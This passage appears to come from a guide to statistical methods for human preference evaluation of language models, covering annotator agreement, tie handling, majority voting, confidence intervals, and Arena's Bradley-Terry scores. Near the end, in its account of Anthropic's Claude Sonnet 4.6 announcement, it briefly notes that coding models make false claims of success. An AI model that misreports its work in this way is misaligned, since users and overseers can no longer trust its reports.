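On a subset of comparisons, the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Each comparison was between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50% and these figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. Corrected for chance, as in kappa, the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.46, against 0.48 in the 2019 paper on Reddit summaries. Agreement between researchers and annotators rose to 0.54, from either 0.17 or 0.28, depending on which of the 2019 figures is correct. The new figures exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which raises them somewhat. The estimate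 across the whole training set was 73%, or 0.46 after correction, which is still a large improvement.

The annotators preferred the best model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, a much more believable figure than 96%. Part of that lead came from length, since the model wrote longer summaries than people did. To remove its effect, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of this form to the votes:

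$$\ln\frac{P(a \text{ preferred})}{P(b \text{ preferred})} = s_A - s_B + c\,\ln\frac{\text{length of } a}{\text{length of } b}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two systems and $c$ is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives the expected preference between summaries of the same length. The model still won about 65% of the time.

Copying no longer worked well on Reddit posts, where simple copying programs did poorly. The best model's summaries shared slightly fewer word pairs with the post than those of the version trained only on human-written summaries (46% against 49%). Supervision was probably not the only cause of this change. The new models were also up to nine times larger and started from versions that had already learned to summarise, and the researchers had filtered the posts and kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48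 tokens.

On news articles, the annotators still preferred the first three sentences to the publisher's highlights, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. This time the researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, where the copied sentences had won by three points or more. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the headline had already made it, and in 10 the highlights included information that was not in the article. The annotators were mostly right, and the reference summaries were poor. Some of the 2019 result on news may therefore also have reflected sound judgement, but the vote counts alone were not enough to establish that.

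High agreement was useful for finding problems, but when Stiennon and colleagues dropped the votes of annotators who agreed less with others, the reward model did not become more accurate.

### Screening annotators and testing on new ones

InstructGPT had to answer a wide range of requests, some of them sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate annotators with four tests. Candidates first flagged text that might be toxic, sexual, violent or political, then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two tests and a 6 on the third, but the final choice was subjective.

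The chosen contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good behaviour lowered the figure to 71%. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Many of these annotators had also supplied the training data, so the result might have reflected only their own tastes. The researchers therefore hired a second group from the same agencies, without giving them the screening test, and used none of their work for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

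The team ran a similar check on the reward model by dividing the contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the training groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time. The gap of under three points means that most of what the models had learned applied to other contractors too.

The unscreened annotators agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened annotators did (77.3% against 72.6%). Screening for agreement with the researchers evidently did not make annotators agree more with one another, though one group may have judged harder items than the other.

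This is good evidence that the win over GPT-3 did not depend on one set of 40 people. It is weaker evidence about the public's preferences, because both groups came from the same agencies. A considerable change of annotators is also more likely to reverse a preference of 52% than one of 85%.

### Experts and lay readers

Expert annotators still disagree with one another. GDPval required its professionals to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The tasks came from real work in 44 occupations and took a professional about seven hours each. For 220 of these tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In the 2025 results, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to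 be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$ as $1 - |H_1 - H_2|$, so a tie and a win counted as half an agreement. Agreement between experts averaged 71% on this measure.

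OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, 5 points less than the experts agreed with each other. Both figures include some agreement by chance, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. If chance agreement was around 50%, the grader reached about three quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. It did worse on work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. The researchers excluded 12 tasks that it could not grade reliably, and they still recommend using human experts.

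Agreement was highest for the weakest models because, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, the models' work was easy to tell from a professional's. Chance would also raise agreement for these models. If two experts each chose the professional's work 90% of the time at random, they would agree 82% of the time. The paper reports no chance-corrected figure because its scores are graded, although weighted kappa and alpha can both handle graded scores.

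The clearest case of experts and lay readers choosing different winners comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and AI models imitated famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared a human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which. They chose the better passage for writing quality and, separately, for closeness to the author's style.

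The researchers tested two kinds of AI text. For the first, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions the writers received. For the second, they further trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only, style | 29% | 51% |
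| Trained on the author, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Trained on the author, style | 74% | 80% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which make the preference look larger than win rates do. It divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. In a forced choice these odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the first. A win rate of 58% becomes $(0.58/0.42)^2$, or about 1.9. The first two rows show win rates calculated from the published ratios.

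When the model had only instructions, the result depended on the choice of annotators, because trained writers preferred the human writing and general readers preferred the AI's. Once the model had trained on the author's books, both groups preferred its writing, general readers by a wider margin.

The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 on the quality of the instructions-only texts. The general readers' 57% can still reflect a real preference, because thousands of votes can reveal a small shared leaning among people who otherwise differ, but it is little help in predicting what any one reader would choose.

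The higher kappa also doesn't prove that the trained writers were better judges. They had written the human passages, though nobody judged their own, and they shared an education that teaches people what to admire. They were also much more likely to reject a passage that AI-detection software identified as machine-written, while general readers barely reacted to the signs of machine writing. Some of those signs, such as clichés, are real faults, but clichés accounted for only part of the effect. A publisher of literary fiction would probably want the trained writers' verdict, but the general readers are closer to the customers of a company selling light reading by subscription.

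Crowdworkers and experts can differ just as much on more routine text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the median rating of several crowdworkers with experts' ratings of the same summaries. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 for every quality, while the experts' varied, so the crowdworkers seem to have barely distinguished between the four qualities. Alpha also counts a constant difference in scores as disagreement, so it could be negative even if both groups ranked the summaries in the same order, for example if experts usually gave a 5 where crowdworkers gave a 4.

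*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the majority verdicts of experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref, a public collection of 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies. The two majorities often differed on individual pairs, but the difference did not show in a leaderboard of only a few models. On the pairs where the majorities differed, three language models used as judges agreed with the crowdworkers somewhat more often than with the experts.

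### Mistakes and differences in taste

When two annotators disagree, one of them may have missed something, or they may want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in HelpSteer2, a collection of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured different replies and at least one of them had a strong preference. Annotators on both sides had strong preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

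The researchers then classified samples of these disagreements by hand. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

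In response to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is wrong. In response to an instruction to pretend to be a database server, one reply described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable interpretations of the request.

An annotator who overlooks an invented fact in a reply has made a mistake, and better instructions, more time or an expert can correct it. When annotators differ in taste, extra votes only measure more precisely how many people are on each side. A clearer prompt might settle some of the remaining cases. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the three researchers who classified them agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. But Zhang and colleagues have a strong case against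 treating every minority vote as noise.

An evaluator can test for carelessness by giving annotators some of the same pairs again later. This separates people with a firm preference, such as for shorter replies, from those who keep changing their choices. In the three-day repeat test described in the previous section, people made the same choice only 68% of the time, so inconsistency alone could account for much of the disagreement between annotators.

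Discussion can also help show why annotators disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers who judged summaries separately agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% when they had discussed them. Much of their disagreement must have come from one person noticing something the other had missed, unless people gave in to a more forceful colleague. Annotators who differ in taste would have less reason to change their minds.

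PRISM shows how model rankings vary when people differ in background and talk about subjects on which they hold firm views. Its participants were born in 75 countries, and they rated replies from 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 was four places lower among Americans, llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic, with zephyr-7b doing well in conversations about controversies but not in ordinary ones, and claude-2 doing the reverse.

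Some of these shifts are probably noise, because regional groups can be small and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on random samples of 100 people varied a great deal. People from different places also ask about different things. But differences remained when people asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

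No model suited everyone. Participants began each conversation by rating up to four replies from different models. Among Americans, even the most popular model received the highest rating only 45% of the time when it was included, compared with the 25% expected if all four were equally good.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer who lets a small panel choose the model for everybody. Smaller panels more often chose a model that the wider population liked less. Panels of 100 American men did worse for the population than panels drawn from everyone. Panels of 100 white Americans did at least as well as representative panels by the population's average rating, but the models they chose left non-white participants worse off. An evaluator with a mixed audience should therefore recruit enough people from each group to report their results separately, since this kind of difference doesn't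 show in the overall average.

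## Turning votes into a margin with an error range

The evaluator reduces the votes to a figure, then estimates how much that figure might have changed with other prompts, other annotators or a retrained model. Different ways of counting the same votes can produce percentages 20 points apart, so this section starts with counting.

### One tally, five headlines

Suppose annotators compare models A and B on 100 prompts. They prefer A on 50 and B on 30, and call the other 20 ties.

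| Figure for model A | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wins out of all votes | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Wins out of decisive votes | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |
| Wins, with ties split | (50 + 10) / 100 | 60% |
| Wins or ties | (50 + 20) / 100 | 70% |
| Margin | 50 − 30 | 20 points |

A's developer could advertise that its model was "as good or better" 70% of the time. B's developer could claim 50%, because B won or tied on 50 of the 100 prompts. The two figures add up to 120% because each developer counts every tie in its own favour.

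Splitting the ties avoids this, and the result always equals 50% plus half the margin. But neither figure shows how many ties there were. A model that wins on 60 prompts, loses on 40 and never ties also scores 60% with a margin of 20 points, although its annotators saw a difference every time.

The score for evenly matched models also depends on how ties are counted. If two models are equally good and annotators call 20% of comparisons ties, each model wins 40% of all votes, wins 50% of decisive votes, and wins or ties 60% of the time. With the same share of ties, a model that wins or ties 55% of the time would be the weaker one.

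In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons against professionals. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) correctly reported this as a wins-or-ties figure and described the leading models as approaching parity. The experts must have preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%, so the model lost more often than it won, however many ties there were. If 10% of the comparisons had been ties, the model would have won 37.6%, and its margin would have been about −15 points.

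### Three annotators and 150 pairs

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to try all five rules on real votes. The researchers trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on automatic scores: a checklist written for each prompt, an overall mark, and code that tests requirements such as word limits. To check whether people preferred the result, they took 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks and, for each prompt, collected one reply from the model before training and one after.

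Three unpaid non-experts, recruited internally, compared the replies in random order without knowing which was which. They could call a tie if the replies were comparable or neither was clearly better. The first three columns below are the published counts for the trained model, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Share of all votes | Share of decisive votes | Ties split | Wins or ties | Margin |
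|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 51% | 84% | 71% | 90% | 41 |
| Annotator 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 55% | 83% | 72% | 89% | 43 |
| Annotator 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 45% | 85% | 69% | 92% | 37 |
| Majority | 76 | 61 | 13 | 51% | 85% | 71% | 91% | 42 |

Annotators preferred the trained model in 51% of comparisons and called most of the remaining pairs ties, so it won almost six times as often as it lost. Without the losses, a reader could take the 51% to mean that the two versions were evenly matched. Weng and colleagues avoided this confusion by reporting losses alongside wins. However, their columns run in the order win, tie, lose, and a reader who mistook the ties for losses would compare 76 wins with 61 losses, calculate a win rate of 55%, and conclude that the two versions were nearly level.

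Of the votes that weren't ties, annotator 3 gave the trained model a larger share than any other annotator did. When ties are counted, annotator 3 gave it only 45% of votes, while annotator 2 gave it 55%. The two differ mainly in how readily they call a tie. Shares of all votes therefore shouldn't be compared between panels, or between months, unless the annotators were equally ready to call ties.

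### What majority voting does to the figure

Evaluators often collect three votes on each item and count only the winner. This can enlarge a lead without any change in what people prefer. If each annotator independently chooses A with probability $p$, A wins the majority when all three choose it or exactly two do:

$$P(\text{A wins the majority}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. More annotators increase the effect.

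| Single votes for A | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |

The 77% from the GPT-2 experiment at the start was based on majority votes. If the formula held there, a single annotator would have preferred the winning model about 69% of the time. The 77% is therefore not directly comparable to results with one vote per item, such as Arena's.

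The formula assumes that A has the same chance of being chosen on every prompt, which is seldom true. Suppose each annotator chooses A with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the other half. Single votes still favour A 60% of the time. Majorities of three annotators favour it on 97.2% of the first half and 21.6% of the second, an average of 59.4%, so taking majorities slightly reduces A's lead.

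The votes that Weng and colleagues collected show signs of such differences between items. Given how rarely each annotator chose the untrained model, two or more of them would have chosen it together about 4 times in 150 if their votes had been unrelated. It won 13 majorities, so the annotators evidently agreed to some extent about which prompts it had handled better. As a result, majority voting barely changed the trained model's share, which was 84% of single decisive votes and 85% of decisive majorities.

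The formula also fails when annotators share errors. Three annotators who always choose the longer reply will cast the same vote every time, so their majority provides no more information than a single vote. Voting reduces the effect of errors that annotators make independently, but it makes the result worse when each annotator is more likely than not to be wrong. If three annotators each have an independent 60% chance of making the same error, the majority will make it 64.8% of the time.

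If ties are allowed, three annotators can return a win, a tie and a loss, leaving no majority. Weng and colleagues give no rule for these splits. An evaluator could call them ties, discard them or ask a fourth annotator, and should decide which before collecting votes.

Taking the majority vote makes sense when each item needs one label, for example to train a reward model. For the headline figure, the share of individual votes is easier to compare with other results, and it doesn't grow just because the evaluator hired more annotators.

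### Putting a range around the figure

A different set of prompts would have produced a somewhat different result. For $n$ independent decisive comparisons, of which a model wins a share $p$, the standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96$ standard errors on either side of $p$. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

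In the example of 50 wins and 30 losses, $p$ is 0.625, $n$ is 80 and the standard error is 5.4 points. The interval is about 52% to 73%. A is probably ahead, but its lead could be trivial or very large.

The trained model's 76 wins in 89 decisive majorities give a standard error of 3.7 points and an interval of 78% to 93%. Wilson's formula, which is more reliable when a share is close to 0% or 100%, gives 77% to 91%. Both intervals are far above 50%.

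Dropping the ties hides how common they were, so it is worth putting a range on the margin as well. Each item counts as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses among all $n$ items, the standard error of the margin is

$$SE_{\text{margin}} = \sqrt{\frac{(w + l) - (w - l)^2}{n}}$$

For the 150 majorities, this comes to 5.3 points, so the 42-point margin has an interval of about 32 to 52. The 20-point margin in the invented example has an interval of 3 to 37.

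The formula should count each of the 150 pairs of replies once, by majority vote, rather than all 450 votes, because the three annotators judged the same pairs. The resulting interval covers uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of annotators. Weng and colleagues established that these three people preferred the trained model to its predecessor. They fairly describe the exercise as a small diagnostic check, since three volunteers provide little evidence about users in general.

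### How many comparisons are enough

An evaluator can turn the formula round before collecting any votes and ask how many would be needed to detect a given lead. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude 50% if the lead is real. A good approximation is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.4}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.4 is half of 1.96 + 0.84. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of one half is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.5 when $p$ is near 0.5.

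| True share of decisive votes | Independent decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many comparisons, so a few dozen can be enough to tell whether a new model beats a much older one, while telling two versions of the same model apart may take thousands.

These figures count only decisive comparisons, so ties increase the number of pairs needed. If annotators tied as often as the majority vote did in the 150-pair experiment, where 41% of items had no winner, an evaluator would need about 1,300 pairs to get 780 decisive ones.

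A test that is too small can also exaggerate the winner's lead. With 100 decisive comparisons, the interval excludes 50% only if the winner gets at least 60%. If the true share is 55%, that will happen less than one time in five. When it does, the reported lead over 50% will be at least twice its real size. If someone runs many small comparisons and publishes only the significant ones, most of the published leads will be exaggerated.

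Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator checks the result five times as votes come in, planning to stop as soon as one model is significantly ahead. The chance of declaring a false winner rises from 5% to about 14%. Fixing the number of votes in advance prevents this.

### When 140 votes are worth about 30

All the formulas so far assume that comparisons are independent. But votes on the same pair of outputs are correlated because one output may be plainly better, and votes from the same person are correlated because people have lasting tastes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much these correlations can matter.

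The researchers tested whether models trained to reason before answering write short stories that are more moving than those by models without that training. Seven students of English and psychology, each paid $100, read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words. They chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall, with no ties allowed. Twenty of the pairs compared GPT-5, which adjusted how long it reasoned, with the older GPT-4o.

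GPT-5 won 84 of the 140 overall votes on those pairs, or 60%. The simple formula gives an interval of 52% to 68%, which would make GPT-5 the winner, but the researchers' interval was 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%.

They obtained it from a mixed model, which estimates separately how much votes vary between pairs and between annotators. For annotator $a$ judging pair $i$, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{GPT-5 chosen})}{P(\text{GPT-4o chosen})} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_a$$

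Here $\beta_0$ is the general preference for GPT-5. The term $u_i$ shifts the odds on one pair for all annotators, and $v_a$ shifts them on every pair for one annotator. The model treats both terms as random draws centred on zero and estimates the spread of each.

In this match-up, the estimated variance was zero between pairs and 0.49 between annotators, which is a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds. With a general preference of around 60%, about two thirds of readers would have personal rates between 43% and 75%. Seven people drawn from such a varied population could easily lean towards GPT-5 by luck. The researchers' interval is as wide as one from roughly 30 independent votes.

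Even with unlimited stories, seven readers would still leave an interval of about 47% to 72%, according to a rough calculation from the same variance. Adding readers would narrow the interval much faster. Reaching 80% power to detect a true preference of 60% would take around 30 readers with 20 pairs each, or some 600 votes, three times the number in the table above.

When votes cluster in only one way, a shorter formula is enough. If each cluster contains $m$ votes and $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes in the same cluster, then $n$ votes are worth about

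$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The researchers estimated a correlation of 0.030 between votes on the same pair. With seven votes per pair, the 140 votes are worth about 119, enough to detect a preference about 13 points from 50%. Those 13 points, which the paper also reports, take no account of differences between readers, so the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was larger.

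An evaluator can also get an interval by bootstrapping, which takes less algebra. A computer draws a new set of pairs at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval. The evaluator can resample annotators in the same way.

The researchers calculated intervals for six questions in each of three match-ups, both by resampling pairs and by resampling annotators. Of the 18 intervals, 10 excluded 50% when they resampled pairs, but only 5 did when they resampled annotators or used the mixed model. On the overall question, GPT-5 came out ahead of GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the draws of pairs.

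That near-certainty applies only to these seven people, who would very probably still prefer GPT-5 if they read other stories. The evidence that readers in general prefer GPT-5 is only suggestive. An evaluator whose annotators are the entire intended audience, such as the seven editors of a magazine, could reasonably use the narrower interval. Most headlines about what "people" or "users" prefer require the wider one.

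The five significant results out of 18 call for some caution because the researchers did not adjust for calculating so many intervals. If the models were equal on every question, about one interval in 20 would still exclude 50% by chance. In the clearest of the five results, GPT-5 won 71% of votes for provoking emotion (58% to 83%) and 69% for empathy (56% to 84%).

The experiment also shows that a majority can mean little when annotators disagree. Two readers chose the same story overall 51.9% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. One reader preferred the reasoning model in 80% of the 60 pairs, and another in 36.7%. Several pairs ended in a 4–3 vote, which replacing one reader could have reversed. The researchers call the majority vote "fragile" under these conditions and recommend reporting how preferences vary between readers.

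### Repeating the evaluation

An interval is a prediction about what a repeat would find, so the best check is to run one. The story experiment came close to this with a second set of 20 pairs, which used the same prompts but new stories from both models and a setting that made GPT-5 reason for about one and a half times as long. GPT-5's overall share was 62.9%, compared with 60.0% the first time, and its shares on the five separate qualities moved by between 1 and 8 points.

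The match makes it less likely that the result depends on which stories were used, but the same seven people read both sets. If they like GPT-5's style more than most readers do, that preference would have affected both results. Sentence length may be one reason for such a preference, since GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average and readers tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. Only a repeat with new readers, like the InstructGPT team's second group of contractors, could test whether these seven readers' preferences are unusual.

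The 2.9-point gap between the two settings is compatible with extra reasoning helping, hurting or making no difference. The researchers estimated that they could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more between two match-ups.

A protocol's reliability in an old evaluation is also a poor guide to its reliability on new, closely matched models. The five qualities come from an earlier scale for judging stories, which its developers tested on 97 stories with five readers each. About 60% of the variation in the readers' average scores reflected differences between stories, and the rest was disagreement among readers. For the frontier models' stories, the equivalent figure for five readers was about 27%. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the newer experiment asked readers to choose between two stories instead of rating each one. But the most likely reason for the drop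 is that the older set mixed human stories with those of much weaker models, so the differences between stories were easier to see. At the newer rate of agreement, an evaluator would need about 20 readers per pair to get back to 60%.

The story researchers used only one story from each model for each prompt, just as Weng and colleagues used a single reply. Collecting several outputs per prompt shows whether the winning model usually writes better or just happened to produce a good output that time.

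Developers who test a training method also have to account for chance in the training itself, such as the order of the examples. The same method can produce a better or worse model on a second run, and developers can't measure this variation from votes on a single trained model, however many they collect.

Suppose the true win rate of models from one recipe varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. An evaluator who collects 780 independent votes on a single model would calculate an interval of ±3.5 points for that model. The interval for the recipe should be about ±10 points, because it must also account for the variation between runs. Spreading the same 780 votes over four separately trained models would narrow the recipe's interval to about ±6 points, although the three extra training runs may cost far more than the annotators.

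Weng and colleagues trained four different base models but asked annotators about only the weakest, so their human result concerns that model alone. The broader evidence for their method comes from automatic benchmarks rather than human votes. The average benchmark score rose by 5 to 9 points on each of the four models, which makes a lucky training run an unlikely explanation for the gains.

### Developers' claims at release

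Companies often cite a preference figure when they announce a new model. In its post *Grok 4.1* of 17 November 2025, xAI said that the new model "is preferred 64.78% of the time" to the one it replaced. The figure came from blind comparisons on live traffic between 1 and 14 November, while xAI was rolling out preliminary versions to a growing share of its users.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* claims that in early testing in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time and to the larger Opus 4.5 59% of the time. MacRumors' *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Brings Improved Coding, Computer Use, and Office Tasks* (2026) dates the release to 17 February 2026.

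The table compares the two companies' disclosures in these announcements with an appendix in which Weng and colleagues described a check they considered minor.

| Detail | Grok 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Previous production model, not named | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Same model before training |
| Source of prompts | Live traffic | Use of Claude Code | Three named benchmarks |
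| Dates | 1–14 November 2025 | "Early testing" | Not given |
| Judges | Not stated | Users, number not stated | Three non-expert volunteers |
| Judges knew which model was which | No | Not stated | No |
| Question asked | Not stated | Not stated | Which reply better satisfies the prompt |
| Number of votes | Not stated | Not stated | 450 votes on 150 pairs |
| Ties | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed and counted separately |
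| Error range | None | None | None, but readers can calculate one |

xAI's test has real strengths. It used the requests people actually send to Grok, and the judges did not know which model had written which answer. The two decimal places are another matter. Sampling error alone would stay within half of the last printed digit only with about 350 million independent votes. With 10,000 votes the interval would be about ±0.9 points, and with 1,000 about ±3.

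How ties were counted could matter more than the number of votes. If nobody could call a tie, 64.78% corresponds to a margin of 30 points. If 64.78% is the share of decisive votes and 40% of all votes were ties, the margin is 18 points. xAI also pooled "preliminary" versions of Grok 4.1, so the released model may have done somewhat better or worse. xAI doesn't say who judged the responses. Blind comparison on live traffic suggests that users did, but the same post describes using other AI models to evaluate responses during training.

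Anthropic rounded its larger figure, which is appropriate for a sample of unknown size, and included some of the users' reasons. Users found that Sonnet 4.6 read the existing code more carefully before changing it and made fewer false claims of success. Such reports help a buyer judge whether the preference would apply to their own work. The announcement does not say whether users knew which model they were working with. If they did, some may have favoured Sonnet 4.6 because it was new, though that would not easily explain a preference over Opus 4.5 if they regarded Opus as the stronger product line.

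Neither company states how many comparisons it ran before choosing which to publish. A developer that tests a model against several rivals, in several products, can publish only the best result without saying anything false.

The 70% result is large enough that most of these doubts would not overturn it, provided that more than a handful of people voted. The 59% result is less certain. About 115 independent decisive votes would make the interval exclude 50%, and a company with Anthropic's user base could easily collect that many. If the figure instead came from ten developers who cast 20 votes each, the simple formula would give an interval of 52% to 66%. But if those developers differed in taste as much as the seven story readers did, the interval would be about 47% to 71%, and most developers might still prefer Opus 4.5.

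## Reading a leaderboard built from votes

Arena ranks 427 language models, which makes about 91,000 possible pairs. Many pairs have no votes because one model was removed from the site before the other was added. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model (1952) to all the votes together, which gives each language model a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one language model would beat the other.

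### One strength per model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each language model has a single strength, a positive number $\pi$, and that A beats B in proportion to its share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

If A has strength 6 and B has strength 3, A wins two thirds of the time. Its odds, meaning wins per loss, are 6/3 = 2. Against a third model C with strength 1, B's odds are 3 and A's are 6, so the odds multiply along the chain:

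$$\text{odds}(A{:}C) = \text{odds}(A{:}B) \times \text{odds}(B{:}C)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula also follows from this product rule. If the rule holds for any three models, we can choose one model R as a reference and define each model's strength $\pi$ as its odds against R. The odds of A against B are then the odds of A against R times the odds of R against B, which is $\pi_A/\pi_B$. The formula therefore holds if and only if odds multiply along every chain.

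Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. With $s = \ln \pi$, the log-odds that A beats B are $s_A - s_B$. Reward models use the same formula to score single outputs instead of whole models.

### Fitting the strengths to votes

Nobody can observe a strength directly, so Arena's software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It maximises the sum, over all votes, of

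$$\ln P(\text{the winner beats the loser})$$

At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, but the predictions for individual match-ups may still be wrong. Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by 60 to 40. The first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, so no set of scores can reproduce all three. The best fit gives A 57% against B and 63% against C, which adds up to A's 120 wins but misses all three results by about three percentage points.

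Arena counts a win as two victories and a tie as one victory for each side, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. Its scores therefore predict win rates in which a tie counts as half a win.

Many people call these scores "Elo", after the system used in chess, but Elo works differently. It updates both ratings after every game:

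$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the rating changes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1500 with $K = 32$. A wins once and rises to 1516, while B falls to 1484. Then B wins once. Because A was the favourite this time, it loses 17.5 points and ends at 1498.5, with B at 1501.5. They have one win each, but the more recent winner is ahead. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, note that Elo gives recent comparisons more weight, whereas Arena's method assumes that models don't change and ignores the order of the votes. Arena's method suits a fixed version of a model better than it would suit a chess player who is improving.

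### From points to win rates

Arena borrows Elo's scale, on which 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)/400}}$$

| Gap in points | Predicted win rate of the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 15 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

When gaps are small, every seven rating points correspond to about one percentage point of win rate. Win rates can also be converted to rating gaps, so xAI's 64.78% win rate for Grok 4.1 would be a gap of 106 points if xAI split ties as Arena does.

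Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Arena had to choose a reference point for the scale, and in the version that Huang and colleagues studied, it set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, to 1,114. So a score of 1,500 on one Arena ranking is not comparable with 1,500 on another.

The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November is based on 9.2 million votes. The error margins and vote counts below come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 that lists the same scores.

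| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
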